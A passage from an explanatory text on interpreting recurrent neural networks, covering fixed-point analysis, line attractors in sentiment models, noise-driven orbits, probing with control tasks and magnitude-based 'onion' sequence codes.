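Walks of several steps reach beyond the nearest neighbours, so the picture can keep some of the overall layout that t-SNE loses. But step 3 also assumes continuity, so the smoothness of a path through training comes partly from the method. Xie and colleagues say that large learning rates or restarts can violate that assumption. The rescaling in step 1 also hides how much each unit varies, so a unit that varies by 0.01 looks as active as one that varies by 1.

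The researchers tried MM-PHATE on a 20-unit LSTM that classified neural recordings from monkeys making reaching movements. They used entropy to measure how widely the units were spread in the picture, and compared this with the loss during training. With MM-PHATE, the spread began to rise as the loss levelled off. With PCA and another method, Isomap, it rose only afterwards. This match in timing is a weak test, since many quantities change when a network stops improving.

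In a second test, the researchers compared the eight units that had higher entropy across time steps with the other twelve. They built a smaller network from each group, keeping the trained weights, and the network of eight classified both training and validation data better. The picture had therefore helped them find a more useful group, though they would need to test random groups of eight to show how unusual that is.

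### Finding the points where the state stands still

A plot shows where the state went on the sequences someone tried. Fixed-point analysis asks where it would go from any nearby state, and why. Researchers trace the method to *Opening the Black Box*, a 2013 paper by David Sussillo and Omri Barak. Write one update of the network as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and hold the input at a constant value $x$. The search then looks for states that minimize

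$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

which is half the squared length of the step the state would take. The weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only $h$. Where $q$ is zero, the state is a fixed point. In the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, the step has length zero when $h = 2x$, so the fixed point is 0 if the input stays at 0 and 2 if it stays at 1.

A large network can have many fixed points, and each search finds at most one, so researchers run the search from many states that the network visits on real data. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, used more than 25,000 starting states and accepted any point where $q$ fell below $10^{-8}$. A state at that limit still moves by about 0.00014 per step, so some of the accepted points are not fixed but move very slowly. This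 hardly matters when the network only has to hold a memory for one sentence.

The next step is to replace the network near a fixed point with a linear one. If $\delta_t$ is the state's small deviation from the fixed point, then

$$\delta_t \approx J\,\delta_{t-1}$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from one state to the next, the same kind of matrix that appears in the gradient product. Its eigenvalues describe what happens to a deviation in each of its characteristic directions.

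| Eigenvalue | What happens to a deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | It halves at every step |
| 0.99 | It takes about 69 steps to halve |
| 1 | It stays as it is |
| 1.1 | It doubles in about 7 steps |
| −0.9 | It switches sides at every step and halves in about 7 |
| Complex pair of magnitude 0.99 | It circles the fixed point and takes about 69 steps to halve |

If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, the fixed point is stable, and nearby states return to it. At a saddle point, deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others. Saddle points often lie on the border between regions whose states move toward different stable points.

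A network's fixed points depend on the input the researcher holds constant. With the input held at 0, the saturated network from earlier, $h_t = \tanh(3\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, works as a switch between two stable fixed points, with an unstable one between them. With the input held at −3, it has only one fixed point, close to −1, and no longer works as a switch. Most studies use an input of zero, which may not correspond to any word.

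### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied these tools to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of network, including LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks, on three sets of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

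The LSTM's activity looked inscrutable when plotted unit by unit. But when PCA was applied to its states from 1,000 test reviews, the first two or three components captured about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions. This comparison and the pooling of so many reviews make the random-walk effect an unlikely explanation. For each review, the state started in the middle of the plot and moved towards one end or the other. Words such as "amazing" pushed it one way and words such as "horrible" pushed it the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

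The search found about 500 fixed points along a curve, called a line attractor. A state near the line moves back onto it, and a state on the line stays where it is, so its position can store a number. Here the line ran in nearly the same direction as the readout weights, so the readout measured the state's position along the line.

The eigenvalues show how long that number lasts. The time constant, $1/|\ln|\lambda||$, is the number of steps after which 37% of a deviation remains. At a typical fixed point, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest direction keeps about 84% of what enters it and the next two keep about 17%.

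In the linear approximation, a word $x$ read $k$ steps before the end changes the final state along the slowest direction by

$$\lambda^k \; r \,\big(\ell^\top J_{\text{inp}}\, x\big)$$

Here $J_{\text{inp}}$ converts the word into a change of state, and $\ell$ and $r$ are the left and right eigenvectors for the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The left eigenvector determines how much of the change enters lasting memory, and the right one gives the direction in which the network stores it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the number in brackets was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative words, and that $r$ pointed along the line. The network therefore mostly keeps a running count of positive and negative words.

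### How much of the prediction does the line explain?

The 90% figure is the share of the states' variance that the line explains, not the share of predictions. To test the linear account, the researchers used the approximation at the nearest fixed point to predict each next state. The error was about 10% of the length of the true state. Predicting no movement might also do well on this measure, because neutral words hardly move the state.

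Over many steps the errors built up, and the linear version drifted away from the LSTM. It was a much less accurate classifier than the LSTM. Linear models can do the task, since one trained directly on it was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The approximation describes the LSTM's mechanism near the line, but it can't replace the LSTM.

Comparing the networks with a word-count classifier, which ignores word order, gives another estimate of what the line leaves out. On IMDB film reviews, the word count reached 88.5% accuracy and beat all four networks, so counting good and bad words accounts for nearly all of their accuracy there. On Yelp, it reached 93.4%, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU, so a couple of percentage points must come from something other than word counts.

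The line appeared in nearly every combination of network and data set, which the researchers took as a sign that different networks learn the same solution. A plain network trained on Yelp was an exception. Its states oscillated, and it was slightly less accurate than the word count.

### What "not" does to the state

A position on a line can't explain how a network processes "not bad", because if every word adds a fixed amount, "not" and "bad" add up to the same total in either order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studies how a GRU trained on Yelp reviews handles such context. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, almost to that of a model that only counts words.

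They began with an artificial language whose rules they could set. Its ordinary words had values from −2 to 2. The word "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. A GRU learned to keep the correct running total, again with a line of fixed points. The two special words worked by pushing the state off the line for exactly as long as their rules applied, which was one step for "extremely" and four for "not".

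The network responds differently to the next word when its state is off the line, because $J_{\text{inp}}$ depends on the current state. For example, "good" can push the state one way from a point on the line and the opposite way from a point beside it. To find words with this effect in the Yelp network, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J_{\text{inp}}$. Large changes followed "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning", so a word that causes a large change isn't always what a reader would call a modifier.

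After "not" or "extremely", the Yelp network's state took 5 to 10 steps to return to the line. The researchers then ran PCA on only the states just after modifiers. Two components captured 96.2% of their variance, with words such as "not" and "never" on one side and words such as "extremely" on the other.

Neither of these directions was among the top two components of the original PCA plot. That plot shows the network's verdict on the review accumulating but not how the network handles negation, because the state moves only briefly in a direction with little overall variance. The researchers found this movement by looking for where the network's response to words changes, and PCA became useful only after they had selected the relevant states.

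Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested the explanation's predictions by adding the effects of modifiers to a simple word count. The improved count, in which a reader can inspect every weight, recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage over the original count. These effects are therefore enough to account for most of the gain, but a different mechanism with the same accuracy could also pass this test.

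### Seven intents, fewer stable points

Sentiment analysis sorts long reviews into two classes. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues instead studied intent detection, in which a network classifies what a user wants from a short request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". Their first data set, SNIPS, has seven intents with about 2,000 requests each.

Earlier work on text classification suggested that a network with seven classes would use six dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes, but the networks often used fewer. With 20 units, the plain network and the GRU needed four components to capture 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. The number changed with the size and type of network, so it doesn't depend only on the task.

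Each request's path began at the zero state and ran outwards to one of seven clusters. The readout weights for each intent pointed towards the centre of its cluster, with an average cosine similarity between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Training partly explains this pattern. It adjusts both the hidden states and the readout weights to raise the correct logit, and a linear readout can classify the final states accurately only if it can separate them.

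With the input held at zero, a 16-unit GRU had three stable fixed points and four saddle points, and a 10-unit plain recurrent network had five stable fixed points and sixteen saddle points. If the search found them all, at least four intents in the GRU and at least two in the plain network had no stable point of their own. A cluster of final states therefore need not have its own attractor. The network makes its prediction as soon as the request ends, which may be long before the state would have settled.

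The second data set, ATIS, contains requests about air travel. About 74% of them have the intent "flight", and some intents have only a handful of examples. A 64-unit GRU reached an accuracy of 93.7% over 16 intents but failed badly on several rare ones. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues explain these differences in performance with two measurements. The silhouette score measures how well an intent's final states are separated from those of other intents, on a scale from −1 to 1. The cosine similarity measures how closely the intent's readout weights point towards the centre of its final states. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

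| Intent | Test requests | F1 score | Silhouette score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

"Flight" does well on both measurements and "meal" does badly on both. For "flight number", the states form a distinct group, but the readout weights point elsewhere. This suggests that retraining the readout might be enough to fix the problem. For "aircraft", the readout weights are well aimed, but the states overlap.

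"Quantity" is an exception. It does well on both measurements, yet most of the requests that the network labelled "quantity" belonged to other intents. The two measurements describe only an intent's own examples, so they don't measure how many examples of other intents land in the same region. The test set has eight requests for "flight number" and three for "quantity", so a single changed prediction would shift their scores considerably.

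### A network that moves only when noise drives it

In both of these tasks, words change the hidden state and the network retains the change. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that have to switch between outputs at random, with no informative input. A hidden Markov model is a simple random process that does this. It has a few hidden states, jumps between them with fixed probabilities, and emits a symbol at each step with probabilities that depend on its current state. In the paper's two-state model, the process has a 5% chance of changing state at each step. One state emits symbol 1 with 99% probability, and the other emits symbol 3 with the same probability.

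Torre and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics. Their main examples had 150 units and used ReLU in place of tanh. At every step the network received 100 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and its readout gave a logit for each of three symbols. Two random sequences can't be expected to match symbol by symbol, so the training loss compared whole batches of sequences, measuring how far one batch would have to shift to become the other. The researchers kept only the training runs that converged, and those networks closely matched the target models' symbol frequencies and the rate at which one symbol follows another.

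Torre and colleagues found that, without input, the network's state always fell to a single fixed point, wherever it started. With noise, it travelled round a closed orbit, always in the same direction. The noise pushed the state outwards and the recurrent weights pulled it back. The state moved slowly through two regions, one for each symbol, and crossed quickly between them. This differs from the natural guess that such a network has two stable points, one for each hidden state, and that noise occasionally knocks it from one to the other.

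To map the orbit, the researchers started many short runs from each location and counted the steps until the leading symbol changed. They also counted how many times the leading logit switched between rising and falling before that change, and they examined the local Jacobian.

| Region | Steps until the leading symbol changes | Reversals of the trend | Local behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | About 5 to 20 | Almost every deviation shrinks |
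| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | About 2 to 4 | Deviations grow in a few directions |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 1 | Steady movement to the other cluster |

In a further experiment, the researchers started 30 runs from the same state and gave them identical, partly different or entirely different noise. Runs that began in a transition stayed together whatever the noise, while runs that began in a cluster spread out more as the noise differed more. Some of these crossed the kick zone and others stayed in the cluster. The noise therefore determines when the network leaves a cluster, but has little influence on the crossing itself.

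### Six units that start the transitions

Torre and colleagues traced the switching to six units, which they call kick neurons. Three start the transition in one direction and three in the other. While the state is in a cluster, the summed input to each relevant unit is far below zero, so ReLU sets its output to 0. In the kick zone the input rises close to zero, where a little noise can switch the unit on, and during the transition it is positive.

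The recurrent weights fit this account. The three units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group.

The researchers then intervened in the running network, using the same starting states and noise as in an undisturbed run of 60 steps. The state stayed trapped in its cluster when they silenced the kick neurons or removed the noise that reached those neurons through the larger populations. When they doubled either the kick neurons' activity or that noise, the state overshot the opposite cluster. Changing other units in the same way did not disrupt the switching.

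This is stronger evidence than the weight diagram because it shows that the transitions depend on these units. Chance is unlikely to explain the trapping. A process with a 5% probability of leaving its state at each step would stay there for 60 steps only about 5% of the time, and the undisturbed runs received identical noise.

The same mechanism appeared in other models. A network trained on three fully connected states developed three orbits, one for each pair of states. But networks trained on chains of three, four or five hidden states still had only two slow regions, so counting clusters in the plot would give the wrong number of hidden states. These networks produced the intermediate symbol probabilities through the angle between the readout weights and the plane of the orbit.

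The orbit also makes it uncertain how faithfully the networks imitate their models. The researchers describe the switching as nearly periodic, but a hidden Markov model doesn't switch at regular intervals. It can change state and return on the next step, and its most likely length of stay is one step. Symbol frequencies and step-to-step rates don't reveal this difference, but a histogram of the lengths of stay would. All the models were also fairly simple, with symmetric jumps and at most three symbols.

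### Why the fixed point was not enough

Unlike the sentiment networks, whose fixed points lay where the computation happened, these networks have only one fixed point, where the state goes when the computation stops. A linear approximation around that point predicts that every deviation will die away. With Gaussian noise added, a stable linear system can keep circling its fixed point, but its states form a single cloud around that point, so it can't stay for a while in each of two separate regions and move quickly between them.

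Torre and colleagues give a related reason. In a linear approximation, noise that averages zero has effects that also average zero, so the outward push must come from the higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out. ReLU produces such a push because it cuts off negative values and keeps positive ones.

Their update equation suggests another difficulty. As printed, it has no bias:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

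With no input, a state of all zeros stays at zero, so it must be the single fixed point. There, every unit is at the corner of ReLU, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so no single Jacobian describes the surroundings. The equation also implies that doubling all the inputs doubles all the states, so the size of the orbit should grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. Torre and colleagues report that it grows linearly with the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Either the trained networks have biases that the equation omits, or the straight line roughly describes a curve.

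The successful approach was to examine the network from many starting points along the orbit while noise was driving it. This takes far more runs than a search for fixed points, and someone has to choose which regions to examine and set their boundaries.

### Paths over depth in looped transformers

A looped transformer seems well suited to fixed-point analysis because its input, the prompt, stays the same on every pass, whereas a network reading a review receives a new word at every step. But attention connects the tokens, and the block updates all their states together, so one token's path may keep turning only because another token's state is still changing.

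Blayney and colleagues found a separate fixed point for each layer. A path drawn through every layer can therefore also look like an orbit, because it retraces the same loop on each pass even though the state at each layer has stopped changing between passes. Showing that a token "orbits" requires a plot with one point per pass.

Even then, a short run can't always distinguish an orbit from slow convergence. Suppose the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair with a magnitude of 0.98 that turns the state by 45 degrees on every pass. After 16 passes, the number Lu and colleagues used for Huginn, the state has circled the fixed point twice and is still at 72% of its original distance from it. On a plot this looks like a lasting orbit, though the state will eventually settle. Computing the eigenvalues or running the network for much longer would show which it is.

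The random-walk effect is also a greater risk here than in the sentiment study, because researchers may fit PCA to the path of a single token. The plot can then show arcs and even loops without any rotation in the model. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the components on other prompts and projecting the token's path onto them.

Even when a token's path really does circle, the idea that this motion performs a step of reasoning, such as carrying a digit in addition, is conjecture until an experiment supports it. The experiment would alter the hidden state partway around the circle and check whether the answer changes as the idea predicts.

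## Where is a given piece of information held, and does it move?

To find out whether a hidden state still holds a piece of information, such as the character read ten steps earlier, researchers train a probe to recover it from the state. They freeze the network, run it on many texts and save each state together with the correct answer. The simplest probe is linear, like the readout, but has its own weights. The researchers then test the probe on new texts and plot its accuracy against the delay, the layer or the time step.

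### Memory signatures

Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, trained a separate nonlinear probe for every delay and every layer. For example, the probe for layer 1 and a delay of 2 uses that layer's current state to predict the character read two steps ago. They arranged the accuracies in a grid with a row for each delay and a column for each character, and called it the network's memory signature. The probes usually had at least as many weights as the recurrent network.

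Accuracy fell steadily as the delay grew. Networks with 640 units gave much better recall than networks with 80. In language models with four layers of 320 units, recall was best from the first layer and worsened with each higher layer. Higher layers may discard details of the input, or they may store them in a form that is harder to decode. When the researchers doubled the depth of the probes for the top two layers, accuracy rose by less than 5%, which slightly favours the explanation that the details are discarded.

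A speech recognizer showed the opposite pattern, with better recall of letters from the last encoder layer than from the first. Its encoder takes sound as input, so it has to identify the letters before it can store them.

A GRU trained on Shakespeare kept a strong memory of "q" but was poor at predicting it. It predicted "y" well but had only a weak memory of it. Koppula and colleagues found such mismatches in other models too. They are partly to be expected, because a network predicts a letter before receiving it as input and can store it only afterwards.

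Memory signatures also reflect correlations between letters. The letter before an "h" is often "t", so a probe could predict the "t" from a state that holds only the "h". A second probe given only the latest letter would show how much of the accuracy comes from these correlations.

### Can a later state hold more than an earlier one?

A state can gain information about an earlier input only if later inputs help to supply it. Mutual information makes this precise. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the first input,

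$$I(x_1; h_{t+1}) \;\le\; I(x_1; h_t) + I(x_1; x_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

The last term is the information the new input adds about $x_1$ once $h_t$ is known. If it is zero at every step, no later state can hold more information about $x_1$ than an earlier one. The term is zero when the inputs are independent of one another, as in a sequence of random digits, but rarely in ordinary text.

A new input can make $x_1$ easier to recover from the state even if it carries no information about $x_1$ by itself. In the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, suppose the second input is random noise and the third always equals −0.5 times the second. The state $h_2 = 0.5x_1 + x_2$ mixes the first input with the noise. The third input then cancels the noise, leaving $h_3 = 0.25x_1$, so an observer can recover $x_1$ exactly.

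The inequality limits what the state holds, but a probe's accuracy can still rise without new information. The network may have rearranged what it already held into a form the probe decodes more easily.

### Presence and influence

In the four-step example, an observer who knows that the second and third inputs are zero can recover the first input exactly by multiplying $h_3$ by 4. But the prediction's sensitivity to that input is only 0.125.

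The two results differ because a probe's weights are fitted to recover the input and can undo the decay, whereas the network's readout weight is fixed at 1. After 20 steps of zeros, the sensitivity to an input is below one in a million, but a probe could still recover the input by multiplying the state by about a million. Its accuracy could stay at 100% while a saliency map faded to almost nothing. In practice, rounding errors and noise limit this recovery because the probe magnifies them too.

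Networks can also fail to use information that a probe finds. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM to recover the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the network chose the wrong suffix, probes for grammatical properties such as case and number could recover much of what it needed from its states. The network may have held this information without using it correctly, but the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed part of the answer themselves.

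### Separating the state from the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTM layers, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

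The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is no better than the linear one on real labels, but it memorizes random ones almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the state represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the most common way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

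The control also changed which ELMo layer scored higher. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which helps with both tasks.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The network's state contains information about which word the network read, so accuracy on random labels depends partly on the state. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on one layer than for comparing two layers.

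For recurrent networks, a control should also account for the time step, because states early in a sequence may differ from later ones regardless of the input. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls on transformers. Its probes predict whether patching a state into the model will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from early positions. The first control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognizing positions. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position.

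### Probing for a method of calculation

A probe can also test a guess about how a network computes its answer. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained GRUs with 15 units to solve bracketed sums, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time. They considered two methods that a network might use:

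- The recursive method works out the innermost bracket first and stores unfinished results for later. After the 3 in the example, its current value is 2 − 3 = −1.
- The cumulative method keeps a running total and tracks whether the brackets mean that the next number should be added or subtracted. After the 3, its total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

The researchers computed both values after every symbol and trained a linear probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict each sequence of values from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted and true values correlated at 0.95 for the cumulative method and 0.52 for the recursive one. On expressions of the same length, another probe predicted with 93% accuracy whether the network should currently add or subtract.

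The recursive and running-total methods end with the same answer and sometimes agree before that, so a state that held only the running total would still predict some of the recursive values. The 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that the network partly follows the recursive method.

The cumulative method doesn't fully describe the network either. The probe's values changed smoothly with every symbol, while the true running total changes only when a number arrives. The fit was also poor for expressions whose brackets all close at the end. These should be the easiest for the cumulative method, because it never has to return to an earlier sign. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network follows the method only roughly.

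### The same information in a different form

A network can keep information in one layer while changing how it represents that information. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) examined how a two-layer LSTM language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. They trained probes on the hidden state, cell state and gates of each layer. When the model preferred the correct verb form, the probes' average accuracy was 91% on the upper layer's cell state and 76% on the lower layer's. When it preferred the wrong form, accuracy fell to 65% and 58%.

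Accuracy was highest around the subject and again around the verb. A present-tense verb itself shows whether the subject is singular or plural, so the second peak doesn't necessarily come from memory.

The researchers then trained a separate probe at each step from subject to verb and tested it at every other step. In correctly processed sentences, probes trained at steps between the subject and the verb worked well at the other steps in between. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the model uses at least two representations, one for reading the subject and another for keeping the information until the verb.

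The test also helped locate errors. In sentences with the wrong verb form, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared, and it fell below chance after a noun of the opposite number. The researchers later used their probes to correct the states while the model was running. The next section covers this kind of experiment.

### Information relays

Probes show what a state holds but not which units carry it to the output. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) developed a measure of which units do in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 recurrent units, on two tasks. In one, the network receives three separate bits and must output them later. In the other, it is shown a moving block and must classify it as large or small, bright or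 dark, and moving left or right.

The network received only zeros between the last informative input and the answer. This delay was either fixed at one to five steps or varied randomly within that range. The researchers trained 20 networks for each combination of network type, task and delay, 720 in total, and replaced any that failed to reach 98% accuracy.

For each of the three concepts in a task, they divide the units into a set $Y_R$ and the remaining units $Y_0$ and calculate

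$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}};\, X_{\text{out}};\, Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

The information that a set $Y_R$ relays is the information it shares with both the input and the output and that the remaining units, $Y_0$, don't contain. If the network always answers correctly, this equals the uncertainty about the concept that remains once $Y_0$ is known. For example, the set relays 0 bits about the block's size if the size can be read from $Y_0$, and 1 bit if $Y_0$ contains no information about size and the two sizes are equally common.

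The number of possible sets doubles with every extra unit, so the researchers use a greedy procedure:

1. It starts with all 12 units in $Y_R$.
2. It tries moving each unit in turn to $Y_0$ and makes the move that loses the least information.
3. It repeats this until one unit is left.

Each unit's score is the total information lost by the time the procedure removes it. The procedure removes the least important units first, and their scores are near zero.

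These scores can differ between equally important units. In the earlier table of quotation marks and parentheses, only the sum of units A and B always shows whether the text is inside a quotation. If the four situations in that table are equally common, either unit alone is enough to tell half the time. Removing one unit therefore loses half a bit, and then removing the other loses the remaining half. The first unit removed scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, although both are equally important.

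To check the scores, Hintze and colleagues set groups of units to zero once all the input had arrived. In all three types of network and on both tasks, zeroing the units with the highest scores for one concept reduced accuracy on that concept more than on the other two. The separation between concepts was incomplete because they were spread over several units, and some units carried more than one.

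Zero may be an unusual value for a unit that normally stores a bit as −0.9 or 0.9, so some of the damage could come from putting the network in a state it rarely enters. But that would probably damage all three concepts, so it doesn't easily explain why the expected one was damaged most.

The researchers also used the scores to improve a plot of a plain network's states. Removing the lowest-scoring units before applying PCA separated the states by the remembered bits more clearly than removing units at random.

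### Does the information move between units?

Hintze and colleagues calculated the scores separately at each time step, which let them see whether the same units kept carrying a concept. In GRUs and LSTMs, the information took about three steps to settle and then stayed largely in the same units. In plain recurrent networks, it moved from one set of units to another during the delay.

This movement appeared mainly in plain networks trained with a fixed delay. When trained with random delays, plain networks kept the information in place much as the gated networks did, probably because the readout uses the same weights at every step. A network that might have to answer at any of five steps needs the information in the right place at all of them, while a network with a fixed delay needs it there only at the step when it answers.

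Hintze and colleagues describe the movement as random diffusion and suggest that it contributes to plain networks' difficulty with long sequences. But the network receives only zeros during the delay, so it applies the same update at every step, and it still answers at least 98% of cases correctly. If two units swapped values at every step, a map of the units would show the information constantly moving, but none of it would be lost.

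*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives another reason to look beyond single units. In networks that repeat a list of inputs, each stored item was spread over many units. The items became easy to see when the hidden state was written in coordinates whose axes were the learned directions that stored them. Movement between units may be an orderly change along a few directions.

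The experiments were also very small, with 12 units and three two-valued concepts per task. A network with hundreds of units has so many possible joint states that estimating the information the units share would take far more data or a cruder approximation. By design, the method applies only after all the input has arrived, so it can show where a network keeps the block's direction but not how the network computes it from successive frames.

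### Information stored by magnitude

Linear probes and maps of units work best when different pieces of information lie along different directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found that small GRUs can store a whole sequence along shared directions and mark each token's position by magnitude. They trained the networks to read up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. During repetition, each token the network produced became its next input.

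In a simplified version with two tokens, a and b have perpendicular directions. The network stores the first token at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.4.

| Sequence | Amount along a | Amount along b |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 1.4 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 0.4 |
| b, a | 0.4 | 1 |
| b, b | 0 | 1.4 |

To repeat a sequence, the network outputs the token with the larger amount, subtracts 1 from that amount, and then outputs the token with the larger remaining amount. For "b, a", it outputs b and subtracts 1, which leaves 0.4 along a and 0 along b, so it outputs a next. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

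No linear probe can identify the second token in this table. The probe's score is a weight for a times the first amount plus a weight for b times the second amount. To detect a in second place, the probe must score "b, a" above "a, b", which requires a larger weight for b, but also "a, a" above "b, b", which requires a larger weight for a. A plot of directions similarly fails because a has the same direction in either position.

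Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate group of directions for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. They tested each idea by copying the relevant part of one sequence's state into another's and checking whether the network then repeated the expected sequence. Neither idea passed this test in the smallest networks. They then noticed the update gates in those networks closing gradually and together as the sequence went on, which suggested that each new token was stored at a smaller scale.

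To test this, they replaced one token with another directly in the final state:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are learned vectors for the two tokens. The scale $s_j$ depends only on the position $j$ and changes mainly exponentially with it. The table shows how often, in percent, each method produced the whole expected sequence.

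| Units in GRU | Linear probe | Copying directions for one position | Copying directions for token pairs | Changing a token by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 31 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 89 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

A nonlinear probe reached 4% on the 64-unit networks, little better than the linear probe. A probe that removed one token at a time, as the network does, reached 97%.

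The researchers also trained 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. In these networks, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, and changing a token by magnitude worked only 41% of the time, so small size alone doesn't explain the result. Without its previous output as an input, a network can't easily peel off the layers, so it learns a different code.

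The evidence that the small networks rely on magnitude is that the magnitude method worked on them and the linear methods failed. The magnitude method's success alone wouldn't prove this, because it also worked on large networks that had separate directions for each position. A magnitude code suits a task in which the network needs the tokens in order, but Csordás and colleagues say it couldn't serve as a general memory from which a network can retrieve any item at any time.

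### Later work on magnitude codes

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the same code in a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. As in the GRUs, later sounds changed the state less. But the same sound changed it in different directions at different positions, and these directions were almost perpendicular for positions that were far apart.

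The researchers proposed a spiral, in which the direction for each sound rotates with position while its magnitude shrinks. They compared this with the original onion formula by editing one sound in the stored state. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, the spiral version worked 72.3% of the time and the onion version 63.1%. When it turned an invented word into a real one, the spiral version worked 92.7% of the time and the onion version 90.1%. Most of the spiral's advantage came from the fourth position onwards, where the magnitudes had become hard to tell apart.

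The surrounding sounds could have caused the changes in direction, since each change in the state also depends on the network's earlier inputs. The edits used only the position and the two sounds being exchanged, which helps rule out the surrounding sounds as an explanation for the spiral's better results. However, Momeni and colleagues studied a single trained network, and they expect that networks of other sizes may use different codes.

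*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the onion code as a counterexample to the idea that networks represent every feature as a direction. Its other counterexamples include transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle. None of these counterexamples rules out linear codes for other features.

More flexible probes could find such codes, but they bring back the problem that control tasks address. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear maps between a network's states and a proposed computation. The nonlinear map matched almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map followed the network's own improvement more closely. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

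## How can one test whether the network uses what the picture shows?

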